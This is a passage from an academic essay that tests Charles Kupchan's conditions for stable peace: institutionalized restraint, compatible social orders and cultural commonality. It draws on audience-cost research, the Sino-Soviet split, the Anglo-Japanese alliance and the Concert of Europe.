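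Much of the evidence comes from former officials, who Mallea and colleagues warn tended to remember the cooperation as smoother than the documents show. The flight over Pilcaniyeu suggests at least some anxiety. Still, the newer evidence suggests that Argentina and Brazil were a fairly easy case. They accepted inspections when neither thought the other was about to gain a decisive advantage and both resented the same outside pressure. No stronger power is pushing the United States and China together in this way.

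### What counts as a check in an autocracy?

Anderson (in Taliaferro et al.) complained that Kupchan never properly specifies institutionalized restraint, especially for non-democracies. He argued that if the concept applies to both the Anglo-American and the Sino-Soviet rapprochements, it must come "in all shapes and sizes", and we need to know where it comes from.

His example is not quite fair, because Kupchan says the Soviet Union and China lacked institutionalized restraint and practised only the strategic kind. But the complaint is still a good one, because if Prussia's constitution and Iroquois custom both count as checks, we need a way to tell which autocracies have them. Kupchan admitted in reply that he could have said more about the political circumstances in which leaders risk accommodation.

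The political scientist Jessica Weeks, whom Kupchan cites, offers a more precise test in her work on audience costs, the penalties leaders face at home for breaking their word. James Fearon had argued in 1994 that these penalties make threats believable, because a leader who will lose office for backing down is less likely to be bluffing. Many scholars concluded that democracies must be better at making believable threats, since voters can remove their leaders.

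Weeks argued in 2008 that autocrats often have an audience too: the senior officials and officers who keep them in power. This audience makes a leader's threats credible only if its members can act together against the leader, they consider backing down worse than never having made the threat, and foreign governments can see that the leader is vulnerable.

A dictator who personally controls the secret police and appointments to high office has much less to fear from colleagues. Nikita Khrushchev did not control the KGB, and Soviet officials secured its support before removing him in 1964. Most of those officials kept their positions afterwards. Argentina's junta removed three of its own presidents between 1976 and 1983, so the generals who dealt with Brazil also answered to colleagues who could remove them.

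To test the argument, Weeks used records of disputes from 1946 to 1999 in which one state threatened or used military force against another. She looked at how often the target responded with military action of its own, on the assumption that targets resist less when they believe a threat. She also allowed for relative power, alliances, distance and the issue in dispute. The estimated chances that the target would resist were:

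| Government making the threat | Estimated chance of resistance |
|---|---|
| Established democracy | about 27% |
| Single-party state | about 27% |
| Military regime | about 37% |
| New democracy | about 44% |
| Personal dictatorship | about 48% |

The estimate for military regimes was not statistically distinguishable from the one for democracies, but the estimate for personal dictatorships was. Democracies did better than autocracies as a whole, but this advantage largely disappeared once Weeks separated autocracies by type. Her results suggest that a government can be credible without elections. It seems to matter more whether anyone around the leader can impose a penalty. This makes the balance between collective and personal rule in China more important than the lack of competitive elections.

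Weeks suggested that the same reasoning applies to the promises of restraint on which a concert depends, and Kupchan agrees, but her data cover only threats. A promise of restraint is credible only if the audience wants the leader to keep it. Generals who want a secret weapons programme to succeed will not punish the leader for continuing it. An audience also cannot punish a breach it does not know about.

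Later work casts doubt on how researchers measure audience costs. Gibler and Hutchison (2011) observed that democracies rarely have disputes over territory, the kind most likely to lead to war. Democratic leaders can therefore choose more carefully which crises to enter, and their threats may succeed for that reason. Weeks controlled for the issue in dispute, but this cannot fully correct for leaders choosing which disputes to start.

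*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) raises the more basic problem that researchers had been using regime type as a stand-in for audience costs, so they could not directly test whether the two go together. It estimates the costs separately and finds that press freedom, the rules for appointing and removing leaders, and historical rivalries all matter in addition to regime type. It also finds that higher audience costs would make the world more peaceful overall. Audience costs may well be real, but regime type is a crude way of predicting them.

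### Whether democracies keep their word

Leaders face audience costs when they break their own promises. But elections regularly replace the leaders who made a promise with people who never made it and may have campaigned against it. A new president who campaigned against an agreement may lose support by keeping it rather than by breaking it.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is the obvious example. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. As Dunlap notes, the Trump administration abandoned the deal in 2018 although Iran was complying. Trump had attacked it throughout his election campaign, so most of his supporters had little reason to punish him for leaving.

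The legal form of the agreement made this easier. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. Barack Obama did not have those votes and never submitted the deal as a treaty. Checks on the president's power had encouraged him to make a weaker commitment, which his successor could drop without asking Congress. This is a serious problem for Kupchan's argument about credible commitments. If a promise needs the approval of strong institutions to become credible, leaders who cannot get that approval will be tempted to make the promise in a form that bypasses those institutions.

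New democracies may be even less reliable. Kupchan himself warns that the transition to democracy can encourage nationalism and weaken strategic restraint, which is consistent with the high resistance that new democracies met in Weeks's data. Argentina and Brazil are an exception, since both were new democracies when they opened their nuclear plants to each other.

Such worries have recurred since. Brazil's science minister said in 2004 that the country should acquire the knowledge to build nuclear weapons, and lost his job over it. Brazil's vice-president later praised nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Spektor reports that Argentine officials worried in the 2000s that Brazil might leave ABACC. He thinks the arrangements have managed mutual suspicion without ending it, which falls short of Kupchan's stable peace.

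ABACC has nevertheless survived many changes of president. If Brazil left, Brazil and Argentina would each lose the ability to inspect the other's plants. The Iran deal also had inspectors, but they inspected only Iran, so the United States had no mutual inspections to lose by leaving. Two agreements are too few to prove much, but they suggest that an elected government is more likely to keep a predecessor's promise when breaking it would mean losing something the government values.

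## Compatible social orders: whose power integration threatens

A government that holds back abroad still needs powerful people at home to go along with it. Kupchan's second condition, compatible social orders, concerns which groups gain or lose once two former enemies start to trade and mix freely. For Kupchan, social order has three dimensions: power among classes, power among ethnic, racial and religious groups, and the organisation of the economy (capitalist or socialist, agrarian or industrial, open or closed to trade).

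When diplomacy has calmed a rivalry and contact between the two societies grows, that contact changes incomes and influence inside each country. Dominant groups that gain from it press for more, while those that lose use their power to stop it, and reconciliation then stalls until one of the societies changes. An aristocracy with inherited privileges, for instance, has reason to fear close ties with a country where birth matters little.

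Kupchan has some evidence that social change can remove such obstacles. Anti-American feeling was especially strong among the British aristocracy, but political reform had reduced the aristocracy's influence by the time Britain sought American friendship. Reform in Sweden also weakened an aristocracy that had obstructed friendship with Norway. In the early nineteenth century, the conflicting interests of the commercial north and the agrarian south held back integration among the German states. Commerce then spread south, and the elites' interests converged before unification in 1871.

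States with incompatible social orders can still take the first steps towards peace, because a few leaders can take them quietly. A landowner loses nothing when two navies stop patrolling the same strait, but may lose a good deal when a trade treaty lets in cheap grain. If Kupchan is right, a rapprochement that fails because of incompatible social orders should therefore break down only after the governments have exchanged concessions, contact has grown and identifiable groups have started to object, in that order.

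### Social order, regime type and ideology

Social order is easy to confuse with regime type and with ideology, meaning leaders' beliefs about how politics and the economy should work. The three can vary separately:

| Pair | Regime type | Social order, as Kupchan judges it | Leaders' ideology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Russia after 1815 | Different | Compatible, since aristocrats dominated both | Different |
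| American North and South in the 1850s | Similar | Incompatible | Divided over slavery |
| Soviet Union and China in the 1950s | Similar | Incompatible | Officially the same, but increasingly in dispute |

The American Civil War supports Kupchan's claim that shared democratic institutions cannot make up for incompatible social orders. North and South kept a rough political balance for decades until westward expansion and the North's faster growth upset it. Owen (2010), in *A review of How Enemies Become Friends*, adds that by the 1850s each side feared the other's institutions would take over the whole country.

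The United Arab Republic, which Egypt and Syria formed in 1958, fits the mechanism even better. Its president, the Egyptian Gamal Abdel Nasser, brought land reform to Syria and in July 1961 nationalised banks and large companies. That September, Syrian officers seized power in Damascus and took Syria out of the union. Kupchan attributes the split to Egypt having alienated every part of the Syrian elite.

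In both cases, though, the two sides shared a government that could impose one side's laws on the other. Syrian landowners lost land because Nasser could legislate for Syria, not because Syrians traded with Egyptians. Separate states can often do business without this danger. Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s and went on buying most of its cotton from the slave-owning South. The two cases are therefore better evidence about unions than about rivals who intend to stay independent.

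### The Sino-Soviet partnership, 1949–1960

China and the Soviet Union are a better test because they did stay independent. They are also a hard case for the view that similar governments get along, since communist parties ruled both.

Mao Zedong's Communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, and Mao went to Moscow that winter to negotiate with Joseph Stalin. In their alliance treaty of February 1950, China and the Soviet Union each promised to support the other against attack. China was soon fighting the United States in Korea, and the war cut it off from the West and made it more dependent on Moscow.

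The two societies then had extensive contact. The Hoover Institution's *Xi Jinping's Russian Lessons* describes China's policy in the 1950s as "wholesale copying of the Soviet model". According to rough figures in *Sino-Soviet split* (2018), 60% of Chinese exports went to the Soviet Union by 1955, and the two countries had exchanged about 10,000 economic specialists by 1960.

In February 1956, Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, denounced Stalin's crimes at a party congress. This was awkward for Mao, whose own style of rule was open to the same criticism. Unrest in Poland and an uprising in Hungary followed later that year. Documents published by the Wilson Center show that Hungarian and Polish advisers working in China often came under suspicion. A Hungarian envoy reported that letters from home were having a bad influence on the Hungarians' mood.

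The two leaderships also disagreed about the economy. Mao wanted to invest in heavy industry and Khrushchev in consumer goods, according to *Investment Priorities and De-Stalinization*. The events in Poland and Hungary intensified the disagreement by raising the question of whether to answer discontent with better living standards or with repression.

The relationship deteriorated quickly from there:

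- **1957.** Moscow promised to help China develop nuclear weapons. Mao turned towards more radical policies at home.
- **1958.** Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a drive to collectivise farming and industrialise at extreme speed, which led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. His forces also shelled islands held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan, which the United States protected.
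- **1959.** Moscow cancelled delivery of a prototype nuclear weapon, and Khrushchev visited the United States to improve relations. When China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap, Mao treated this as a conspiracy with Soviet connections.
- **1960.** The quarrel became public in April, in articles for the ninetieth anniversary of Lenin's birth. In July, Khrushchev decided to recall all the Soviet experts from China.

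The military alliance lingered until the mid-1960s, and in 1969 the two countries fought on their border.

### What ended the partnership

Kupchan gives two explanations of the Sino-Soviet split that do not quite match. In one passage he blames both ideological tension and the conflicting social demands of an industrialising Soviet Union and an agrarian China. In another he says the split "originated from clashes over ideology" and later became a security rivalry. Only the first supports his claim about social order.

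Historians have debated the causes of the Sino-Soviet split. Xia, Mastny and colleagues (2008), in *Roundtable IX 25*, review Lorenz Lüthi's *The Sino-Soviet Split*, a history based on archives from several countries. Lüthi considers ideology the most important cause. In his account, China had imported a cautious, bureaucratic form of Stalinism, but Mao came to prefer the earlier, revolutionary form, which relied on mobilising the masses. Disagreements over Stalin's legacy and coexistence with the West worsened relations further.

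Yafeng Xia, who edited the reviews, offers the explanation closest to Kupchan's. He thinks disagreement was inevitable because Soviet communism was 30 or 40 years older than China's. Soviet leaders had already seen the damage that rushed policies could do, and they had a recognised place among the great powers. China was very poor and shut out of the United Nations, so its leaders thought they had little to lose from confrontation.

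Sergey Radchenko, another reviewer, thinks ideology provided the context of the split but did not cause it. In his view, China resented being the junior partner, and Mao wanted to lead the communist movement himself. His best evidence is that Liu Shaoqi and Deng Xiaoping backed away from Mao's radical economics after the Great Leap but still supported his hard line towards Moscow. Relations also did not improve when Mao died in 1976. Radchenko suspects that Mao repaid Soviet loans early because debt gave Moscow leverage.

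Gregory Clark gives security more weight. In *Book Excerpt*, from *In Fear of China*, he traces the dispute to Taiwan. He argues that China attacked the islands in 1958 because it counted on Soviet nuclear support, and that it had to back down when Moscow would not risk war. Lüthi thinks Mao instead wanted to restart talks with Washington and rouse the Chinese public for the Great Leap. He also thinks Mao preferred the Taiwanese troops to stay on the islands, because they kept a symbolic link between Taiwan and the mainland. If so, China did not suffer the defeat that Clark describes, and the crisis is weaker evidence for his explanation.

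The security account also has to allow for Chinese leaders' reluctance to break with Moscow. After a bitter clash with Khrushchev in 1960, Peng Zhen, a senior Chinese official, told an internal meeting that neither country could do without the other. Dong Wang, a third reviewer in Xia and colleagues, quotes him and takes the remark as a sign that Chinese leaders still saw unity as a strategic necessity.

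Kupchan's mechanism requires a dominant group in at least one country to lose from integration and then block it. Such a group is hard to find in this case. The Chinese Communists had dispossessed the landlords and were taking over private business, so no independent landed or commercial class could veto foreign policy. Mao and Khrushchev made the decisions themselves. Khrushchev withdrew the experts, and nobody has shown that Soviet managers or workers were demanding it.

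China's social order does not explain the timing of Mao's decisions very well either. Michael Sheng, a fourth reviewer, writes that in March 1955 Mao told his agriculture chief to slow collectivisation because peasants were killing their pigs and water buffalo. By early May, when China was just as agrarian as it had been in March, Mao was criticising the same man for being too cautious.

A defender of Kupchan could reply that the ruling parties were the dominant groups, and that contact with the Soviet Union threatened Mao's position in his party. This is plausible, since Khrushchev's speech gave Mao's critics an argument and Mao suspected Peng Dehuai of having Soviet support. But in that case the threat came from political ideas and rivals inside the party, and did not depend on China being agrarian and the Soviet Union industrial.

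The split is therefore decent evidence that close contact can endanger rulers who start out as allies, but weak evidence for the claim about social order. Ideology and the struggle for leadership explain more of it, and they are hard to separate because Mao used ideological arguments to claim leadership. The reconciliation of the 1980s doesn't separate them either. *The Soviet Union and China in the 1980s* notes that the ideological rivalry had disappeared by then, but Radchenko points out that China could also deal with Moscow as an equal.

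### Haas and Owen on ideological distance

The political scientists Mark Haas and John Owen treat ideology as central. According to Redd's (2007) summary, Haas's book *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics, 1789–1989* argues that the greater the ideological distance between the leaders of two states, the more likely each side is to see the other as a threat. Ideological distance is how far apart the leaders' beliefs about political and social order are, and it can vary even among states with the same form of government.

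Leaders have two reasons to fear a state with opposing beliefs. Its example may inspire opponents at home to overthrow them, and they expect it to be hostile abroad. According to BookCurl's *The Ideological Origins of Great Power Politics, 1789–1989*, Haas tested this idea on five periods: the 1790s and the 1930s in Europe, the Concert of Europe, the Sino-Soviet partnership and the last years of the Cold War. Leaders' perceptions of threat followed ideological differences in all five.

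Owen's evidence covers a longer period. *Review Essay on The Clash of Ideas in World Politics* (Haas, 2012) reports that Owen found more than 200 occasions since 1510 on which states used force to change or preserve another country's regime. Governments would hardly do this if they cared only about other states' power. Owen thinks ideological difference becomes dangerous when elites disagree across borders about which regime is best and either governments are vulnerable to revolution or a great-power war breaks out.

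Owen's cases of forcible regime change cluster in 1520–1650, 1770–1850 and the years from 1917 onwards. These periods cover about 300 of the 500 years he studied, so about 60% of the cases would fall within them even if they were spread evenly. The clustering supports his theory only if the actual share is much higher. Forcible regime change is also something strong states mostly do to weak ones, so it is weaker evidence of how two great powers treat each other.

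Haas thinks Owen underestimates ideology in calmer periods, because the losing side in an ideological contest stays afraid even when the winning side feels secure. Russia's tsars, for example, had strong strategic reasons to ally with republican France, but they resisted an alliance for years because they feared its effect on Russian society. They eventually made the alliance, and Haas admits he has struggled to work out how strong strategic pressure must be before it overrides ideology.

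Haas's later book *When Do Ideological Enemies Ally?* (2021) explains such alliances by the ideological distances between states and how vulnerable their regimes are to ideological change at home. This helps explain the case of the tsars, but large exceptions remain. Mao moved towards the United States from 1969, during the Cultural Revolution, his most radical period. He did so because he feared the Soviet Union, whose official beliefs were far closer to his own.

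Ideological similarity may even have contributed to the Sino-Soviet rivalry, an effect that a measure of ideological distance alone would not capture. Both parties claimed to interpret the same doctrine, and the communist world could have only one final authority. The Diplomat's *Beijing Lost the Sino-Soviet Split, But That Didn't Matter in the End* (2016) observes that the Western bloc had no such contest, because Britain did not want to challenge American leadership.

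*The Ideological Peace* (2026) finds that ordinary people feel less threatened by foreign countries that share their left-wing or right-wing views, and are less willing to support sanctions or force against them. This makes Haas's mechanism more believable, though his theory is mainly about leaders.

Haas and Kupchan both count the Concert and the Sino-Soviet partnership as evidence, so the outcomes of these cases cannot show which of them is right, but the timing of the trouble might. If Haas is right, ideological difference should make leaders suspicious from the beginning and discourage even a first concession, whereas Kupchan would expect incompatible social orders to cause little trouble until the two societies begin to integrate. Haas would also expect the opponents to be rulers who fear revolution or attack, while Kupchan would expect any powerful group whose income or status is at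 risk.

### Judging compatibility in advance

Kupchan uses "compatible" to mean sometimes that two social orders are similar and sometimes that integration benefits the dominant groups in both. The mechanism depends on the second sense, but integration does not always benefit the dominant groups in similar orders. Stephen Rock, whose 1989 book on great-power rapprochement Kupchan summarises, argued that different economies are often better partners. A country that exports raw materials and one that manufactures goods can both gain from trade, while two manufacturing countries compete for the same customers.

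Rock and Kupchan can each be right about some cases, depending on who holds power. When an agrarian country opens trade with an industrial one, landowners who export grain will gain and local manufacturers will probably lose. If landowners run the country, integration strengthens the dominant group even though the two economies are very different.

The second sense makes the claim true by definition if we call two social orders incompatible only after seeing powerful groups block a peace.

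Because compatibility has three dimensions, it is also easy to fit the label to the outcome. Kupchan emphasises class when he explains the Concert's success, calling its members compatible because aristocrats dominated all of them, even though some were more commercial than others. He emphasises economic development when he explains the failure between the Soviet Union and China, calling them incompatible because one was industrialising and the other agrarian, even though communist parties had displaced the old upper classes in both.

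If any two countries have an even chance of matching on each of the three dimensions, independently of the others, they will match on all three one time in eight and differ on all three one time in eight. In the other 75% of cases, a scholar who already knew the outcome could find at least one similarity to explain a success or at least one difference to explain a failure.

A fair test would fix the judgement beforehand. For each pair of rivals, researchers who did not know how the story ended would:

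1. Name the groups that controlled the government, the army and the main sources of wealth in each country, using evidence such as landholding, state ownership and the ethnic make-up of the cabinet.
2. Specify the integration under discussion, since a tariff cut, open migration and a common parliament threaten different people.
3. Estimate whether each group would gain or lose, and whether it could block the policy.
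4. Predict which groups would object and at what stage.

Other researchers would then check the predictions against the record. Kupchan's claim would gain support if the predicted groups resisted at the predicted stage, and if peace attempts failed more often where powerful groups stood to lose. The claim would weaken if many attempts succeeded even though powerful groups stood to lose, or if such attempts usually failed before the societies had much contact. Historians would find it hard to forget how well-known cases ended, so a pair whose outcome is still open, such as the United States and China, would be a cleaner test.

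## Shared identity: cultural commonality and political narrative

Cultural commonality, Kupchan's third condition, is what former enemies already have in common before they make peace, such as a religion. Two peoples can share a religion for centuries without feeling that they belong together. A shared identity, the sense among elites and publics that they belong to one group, mostly comes later, after politicians and writers have worked to build it.

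A shared identity that reconciliation helped to create cannot have been a condition for starting it. Rapprochement needs only compatible identities, meaning, for example, that being a loyal Briton no longer involves opposing the Americans.

### Choosing a rival and telling a story

Kupchan thinks a government usually approaches the rival whose culture is most like its own because the similarity is a first hint that the approach might succeed.

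Culture matters again at the end of the process, when officials tell a story of kinship. The story often includes a new account of the past that plays down old wars, and newspapers, companies, teachers and novelists help spread it.

Kupchan's reason for putting similarity first comes from the French sociologist Émile Durkheim. Durkheim thought that simple communities hold together because their members are alike, and that they can only later specialise and depend on one another's differences. Kupchan treats a new peace between states as a simple community. If he is right, trade between two very different peoples can make both richer without making them feel closer.

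Leaders may also need to maintain the narrative of shared identity. Kupchan draws on Janice Bially Mattern's work on the Suez crisis of 1956, when the United States forced Britain and France to abandon an attack on Egypt. She argues that American and British leaders used language to preserve their common identity while their interests diverged. The friendship recovered, but the common identity had not stopped the United States from exploiting Britain's financial weakness, so at most it limited the damage.

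### How far culture can change

Kupchan accepts that politics can redefine who counts as kin. Europe's Catholics and Protestants once fought each other and now mostly live together peacefully. Norwegians defined themselves against Sweden in the nineteenth century, and both peoples now think of themselves as Nordic. In the 1990s, by contrast, Yugoslavs stopped seeing one another as kin.

Kupchan limits what political narrative can achieve by drawing on the philosopher Ernest Gellner's idea of "entropy-resistant" traits, which do not spread evenly through a society over time. People who move from the countryside to a city soon stop being recognisable as villagers, but their skin colour stays the same and their descendants often keep their religion. Kupchan infers that a narrative of shared identity needs some existing commonality to build on. He writes that it was hard enough to convince the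 French that they shared a heritage with the Germans, and that convincing them of their affinity with Turks would be much harder.

Gellner's idea does not quite support this limit, because a trait can stay unevenly spread and still lose its political importance. Poland is still mostly Catholic and Sweden's religious tradition is still Lutheran, but nobody expects the two countries to fight over religion.

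Kupchan's cases also suggest that culture matters more for some kinds of peace than for others. He partly blames rivalry between Malays and Chinese for Singapore's expulsion from Malaysia in 1965. Two years later, both countries helped found ASEAN, which he counts as a success. The other founders were Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines, which are mainly Muslim, Buddhist and Catholic, respectively. Kupchan points out that ASEAN has kept out Australia and New Zealand, mainly because most of their people are not of Asian descent. But if being Asian is enough to make Thais and Filipinos culturally similar, the condition is fairly easy to meet.

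### The contrast with Huntington

The American political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in *The Clash of Civilizations* (1996) that the main conflicts after the Cold War would follow the boundaries between civilizations, such as the Western, Islamic and Chinese. Kupchan agrees that these boundaries matter but rejects what he takes to be Huntington's conclusion, that different civilizations are destined to clash. He argues instead that culturally similar states are unusually well placed for stable peace.

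If cultural commonality is necessary for stable peace, culturally dissimilar states can never reach the point where war between them becomes unthinkable, but they can still trade, form alliances, deter each other or join a concert.

Kupchan's practical advice is closer to Huntington's than the contrast suggests. He recommends building zones of peace within cultural groupings rather than across them, and says Turkey's natural partners may be in the Middle East rather than the European Union. Huntington was also less fatalistic than Kupchan implies. He wanted the leading states of different civilizations to stay out of one another's conflicts and to negotiate together to contain wars along the boundaries between civilizations, an arrangement close to a concert.

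### The Anglo-Japanese alliance

Britain and Japan are Kupchan's main example of a friendship that failed because of cultural differences, despite the strategic reasons for it. The two countries had been wary of each other for half a century, according to *An Impossible Position*, Marlisha Cordell's summary of her archival research for the North American Conference on British Studies. They came together because Britain feared that Russia threatened its position in China and India, and Japan feared a Russian advance into Korea.

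*The Russo-Japanese War* recounts that Britain briefly saw Germany as a partner against Russian expansion in China, and that the colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, wanted closer relations with Berlin. In 1899 Chamberlain publicly called for an understanding between the "Teutonic race" and the two branches of the Anglo-Saxon one. This fits Kupchan's idea that governments look first to culturally similar states. But the talks with Germany produced no agreement, and in January 1902 Britain signed a treaty with Japan instead.

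Under the treaty, each ally would stay neutral if the other fought one enemy and would join the war if a second enemy entered it. This helped Japan in its war with Russia in 1904–1905, because France, Russia's ally, would have risked war with Britain by taking part. The allies strengthened the treaty in 1905 and renewed it in 1911.

British opinion needed some preparation for the 1902 alliance with Japan. Ding (2026), in *Selective Racism, the Daily Mail, and the Anglo-Japanese Alliance*, shows how the *Daily Mail*, a popular newspaper, presented Japan more favourably to its readers in the years before it. The paper defended the Japanese in racial terms while printing racist attacks on Jewish immigrants and on the Boers, the white Protestant settlers whom Britain was fighting in South Africa. Ding concludes that the paper put the needs of the empire ahead of any consistent racial ranking.

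Some Japanese of the Meiji era (1868–1912) told a similar story. Henning's *Breaking Company* describes how they claimed racial similarities with Anglo-Saxons and stressed their differences from other East Asians. These claims may seem absurd, as were many of the claims about Anglo-Saxon blood that circulated in London and Washington. A kinship story can evidently work even if little of it is true, provided its audience is willing to believe it.

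Much of the empire lacked that audience. Heere (2019) explains in *Empire Ascendant* that the alliance countered talk of a "yellow peril". But it was controversial among white settlers in Australasia and North America, whose governments restricted Japanese immigration.

During the First World War, Japan seized German possessions in China and the Pacific and sent destroyers to escort Allied ships in the Mediterranean. In 1915 it alarmed its ally Britain by demanding sweeping privileges in China. At the Paris peace conference in 1919, Japan asked for a statement of racial equality in the founding document of the League of Nations. Most delegates who voted backed the proposal, but Australia's prime minister, Billy Hughes, fought it, Britain did not support it, and the American president, Woodrow Wilson, ruled that it needed a unanimous vote.

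The alliance came up for renewal soon afterwards. In December 1921, at a conference in Washington, the United States, Britain, Japan and France signed a treaty that replaced it with a promise to consult one another about disputes over their Pacific islands. The alliance formally ended in 1923.

### Race or American pressure?

Kupchan says the rapprochement between Britain and Japan failed partly because racial differences estranged the two countries. At a talk in 2010, he said the British had never felt as comfortable with the Japanese as with the Americans.

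The British documents point to the United States instead. In February 1920, the War Office advised that avoiding American hostility had to be "the dominating factor" in deciding whether to renew the alliance. Cordell finds that as late as June 1921, most officials who wrote policy papers still thought the alliance was useful for restraining Japan. But Britain owed the United States a lot of money, its Admiralty regarded American naval power as a real threat, and Washington said it would regret any renewal.

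British leaders did not choose the Americans out of affection, and variously called them unreliable, temperamental and arrogant. This fits poorly with Kupchan's account, which dates the end of British planning for war with the United States to 1904. If war between the two countries had become unthinkable, it is hard to explain why the Admiralty was worrying about American warships in 1921.

The dominions, the self-governing parts of the empire, also divided over renewing the alliance in a way that race alone would not predict. Canada opposed renewal because it feared a conflict with the United States, according to Alexander's *The U.S. Stops the March to War*. Hughes, who had fought the racial equality proposal two years earlier, wanted to keep the alliance. So did the British prime minister, David Lloyd George. The Spectator (1921) reported that he said a foreign policy based on racial division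 between East and West would be fatal to the empire.

Britain could have kept the alliance by doing nothing, so indifference does not explain its end either. British law officers concluded that the treaty would stay in force until a year after one side gave notice, as The Spectator reported that July.

One possible reply is that American hostility was itself racial. Búzás (2013), in *The Color of Threat*, argues that under certain conditions states overestimate the threat from racially different states and underestimate the threat from racially similar ones. *Race and International Politics*, a dissertation that develops a similar theory, applies it mainly to Washington, arguing that prejudice inflated American fears of Japan and that Britain went along. This is plausible, since the United States did not panic in the same way about Britain's much larger navy. But Japan was also expanding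 in China and the Pacific, so some of the American fear would probably have existed without prejudice.

If Búzás's account is right, race helped to end the alliance, but the decisive prejudice was that of a third country powerful enough to make Britain choose between it and Japan. Kupchan's theory instead requires that cultural distance between Britain and Japan themselves kept the two apart.

American pressure explains well why the alliance ended, but not why it never became a friendship. Race and rivalry in China may be part of the reason. After nearly twenty years, British officials still valued it largely as a way to keep an eye on Japan. By then Russia, the threat that had prompted the alliance, was in a civil war. Since Kupchan leaves out alliances against a passing threat, it is debatable whether this one belongs in his study.

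### Did Anglo-Saxon kinship do any work?

If American power decided the Japanese case, it may also have decided the Anglo-American one. Stacie Goddard took this view in her review in Taliaferro and colleagues. She allowed that talk of Anglo-Saxon brotherhood may have helped persuade the British public to accept Britain's retreat, but called it "a decorative sprinkling" on a strategic decision.

The timing supports her on the first step, since Britain gave way over Venezuela before talk of kinship peaked. Britain's settlements of its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907 also support her, because Britain reached them under similar strategic pressure without a story about common ancestors.

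But Goddard may concede more than she intends, because a story needed to sell a policy is one of the policy's causes. The British cabinet had hidden its early naval withdrawals because it expected an outcry, which suggests that public opinion could have limited later concessions. It is hard to know whether the public would have accepted those concessions without the Anglo-Saxon rhetoric.

Cases where strategy and kinship conflicted are more informative. Britain and Germany were close by the racial standards of the time, and their royal families were related, but they went to war in 1914. Britain and Japan became allies even though they were distant by the same standards. Strategic interests outweighed kinship in both cases. Kupchan could fairly answer that he never called similarity sufficient for peace, and that an alliance is not a stable peace. The two cases still suggest that culture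 is a weak guide to whether great powers will cooperate.

### Cronin's other sources of identity

Kupchan cites the political scientist Bruce Cronin in support of cultural commonality, since Cronin says a community of states needs a shared characteristic, "such as a common ethnicity". But Kupchan says elsewhere that Cronin's list also includes region and regime type. In *Community Under Anarchy* (Cronin 1999), the shared characteristic can even be great-power status.

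Cronin calls the result a transnational identity, meaning a social identity that crosses state borders. States form one when they share a trait, a relationship and an experience, when each gains from the others' success, and when their leaders come to see themselves as a distinct group. It helps to have an outsider for contrast, such as autocracies for democracies, or small powers for great ones. Cronin argues that the type of identity determines the type of security arrangement:

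| What the states have in common | Arrangement | How they behave |
|---|---|---|
| Only that they are sovereign states | Balance of power | Form alliances against whoever grows too strong |
| Great-power status | Concert | Consult and act jointly |
| A region | Security community | Settle disputes peacefully and demilitarise |
| Regime type or ideology | Common security association | Protect one another's form of government |
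| A sense of being one nation | Union | Merge under one government |
| Membership of a world community | Collective security | Act together against any aggressor |

If Cronin is right, asking whether two countries have enough in common is too vague, because different arrangements depend on different kinds of commonality. A shared regime type would matter a great deal for an association of monarchies or of communist states, but not for a concert.

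Cronin also disagrees with Kupchan about the facts of at least one case, Italy, which Kupchan lists among the unions that followed cultural lines. Cronin describes the Italian states before unification as lacking a common language or culture, which would mean that nationalists built their shared identity. Both descriptions are defensible, since most Italians were Catholic but spoke dialects that other Italians could barely follow. Whether Italy supports Kupchan's argument depends largely on his choice to treat language as less important than religion.

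Cronin's theory risks being circular too. If the only evidence that the great powers had a common identity is that they cooperated, the identity can't explain the cooperation. Cronin repeats a reviewer's warning that arguments about identity are "methodologically treacherous". To avoid the circularity, a historian would have to find leaders describing themselves as a group with common duties before the cooperation began, or when it required them to give something up.

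### Joint custodians of order

In Cronin's account, great powers share an identity based on their role rather than their culture. They see themselves as an exclusive group with special rights and responsibilities for managing security. Humphreys thinks a concert needs no common identity, but he also requires its members to recognise one another as great powers, so he and Cronin disagree less than it seems. Cronin also requires members to believe in some common good, because he doubts that self-interest alone would produce enough trust.

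Such a role could develop through meetings. In their review of Jennifer Mitzen's *Power in Concert*, Buzan and Lawson explain her argument that public commitments made in face-to-face forums encouraged states to restrain themselves and to develop more general interests. A government that has given its reasons in front of the others finds it awkward to act against those reasons later. According to another review of the book, Mitzen admits that this pressure sometimes fails. The mechanism does not require common ancestry or a common religion.

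The Washington conference of 1921–1922 is a partial test of restraint across a cultural divide. Japan's naval planners wanted at least 70% of American strength, but Japan settled for 60% in battleships, under a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, the Japanese prime minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, hoped to raise his country's standing by helping to uphold peace in the region. He also wanted to save money.

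The arrangement held for about a decade. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty. The depression and the army's growing power at home were major causes, but the other members had also been reluctant to treat Japan as an equal. They had rejected its racial equality proposal in 1919 and given it the smallest of the three quotas, and in 1924 the US Congress barred Japanese immigrants. This left Japanese politicians who favoured cooperation with less to show for it.

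This suggests that cultural difference can also hurt cooperation when governments use it to rank each other. Japan and its partners could cooperate without a story about kinship, but cooperation was harder when the partners treated racial difference as a reason to deny Japan equal rank. Governments can fix this more easily than they can invent a common ancestry, because they only have to stop insulting each other and accept each other as equals.

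The custodians of an international order also have to agree on what they are protecting. In 1918 Konoe Fumimaro, a young nobleman who later became Japan's prime minister, published an essay against a peace that he thought would preserve British and American advantages. He complained about racial discrimination and about access to colonies and raw materials. More cultural similarity would have done little to resolve the second complaint, since Germany, which was culturally much closer to Britain, had made a similar one before 1914.

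## The Concert of Europe as a test of the three conditions

In 1815 the great powers of Europe agreed to protect a territorial settlement jointly. By 1820 they were quarrelling over whether to protect monarchs against revolution as well. Britain and France were consolidating constitutional monarchy, while Austria, Prussia and Russia meant to keep absolute rule. None of Kupchan's other cases shows great powers with such different governments exercising restraint for so long, so the Concert is the most relevant of them for judging restraint between the United States and China.

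### Troppau, 1820

Lascurettes finds four main rules in the treaties of 1814 to 1818. The great powers claimed a special status above other states. They would change borders only together, and they would meet when a crisis threatened the peace. They would also favour conservative governments over revolutionary ones, but they had not settled how far to take this preference.

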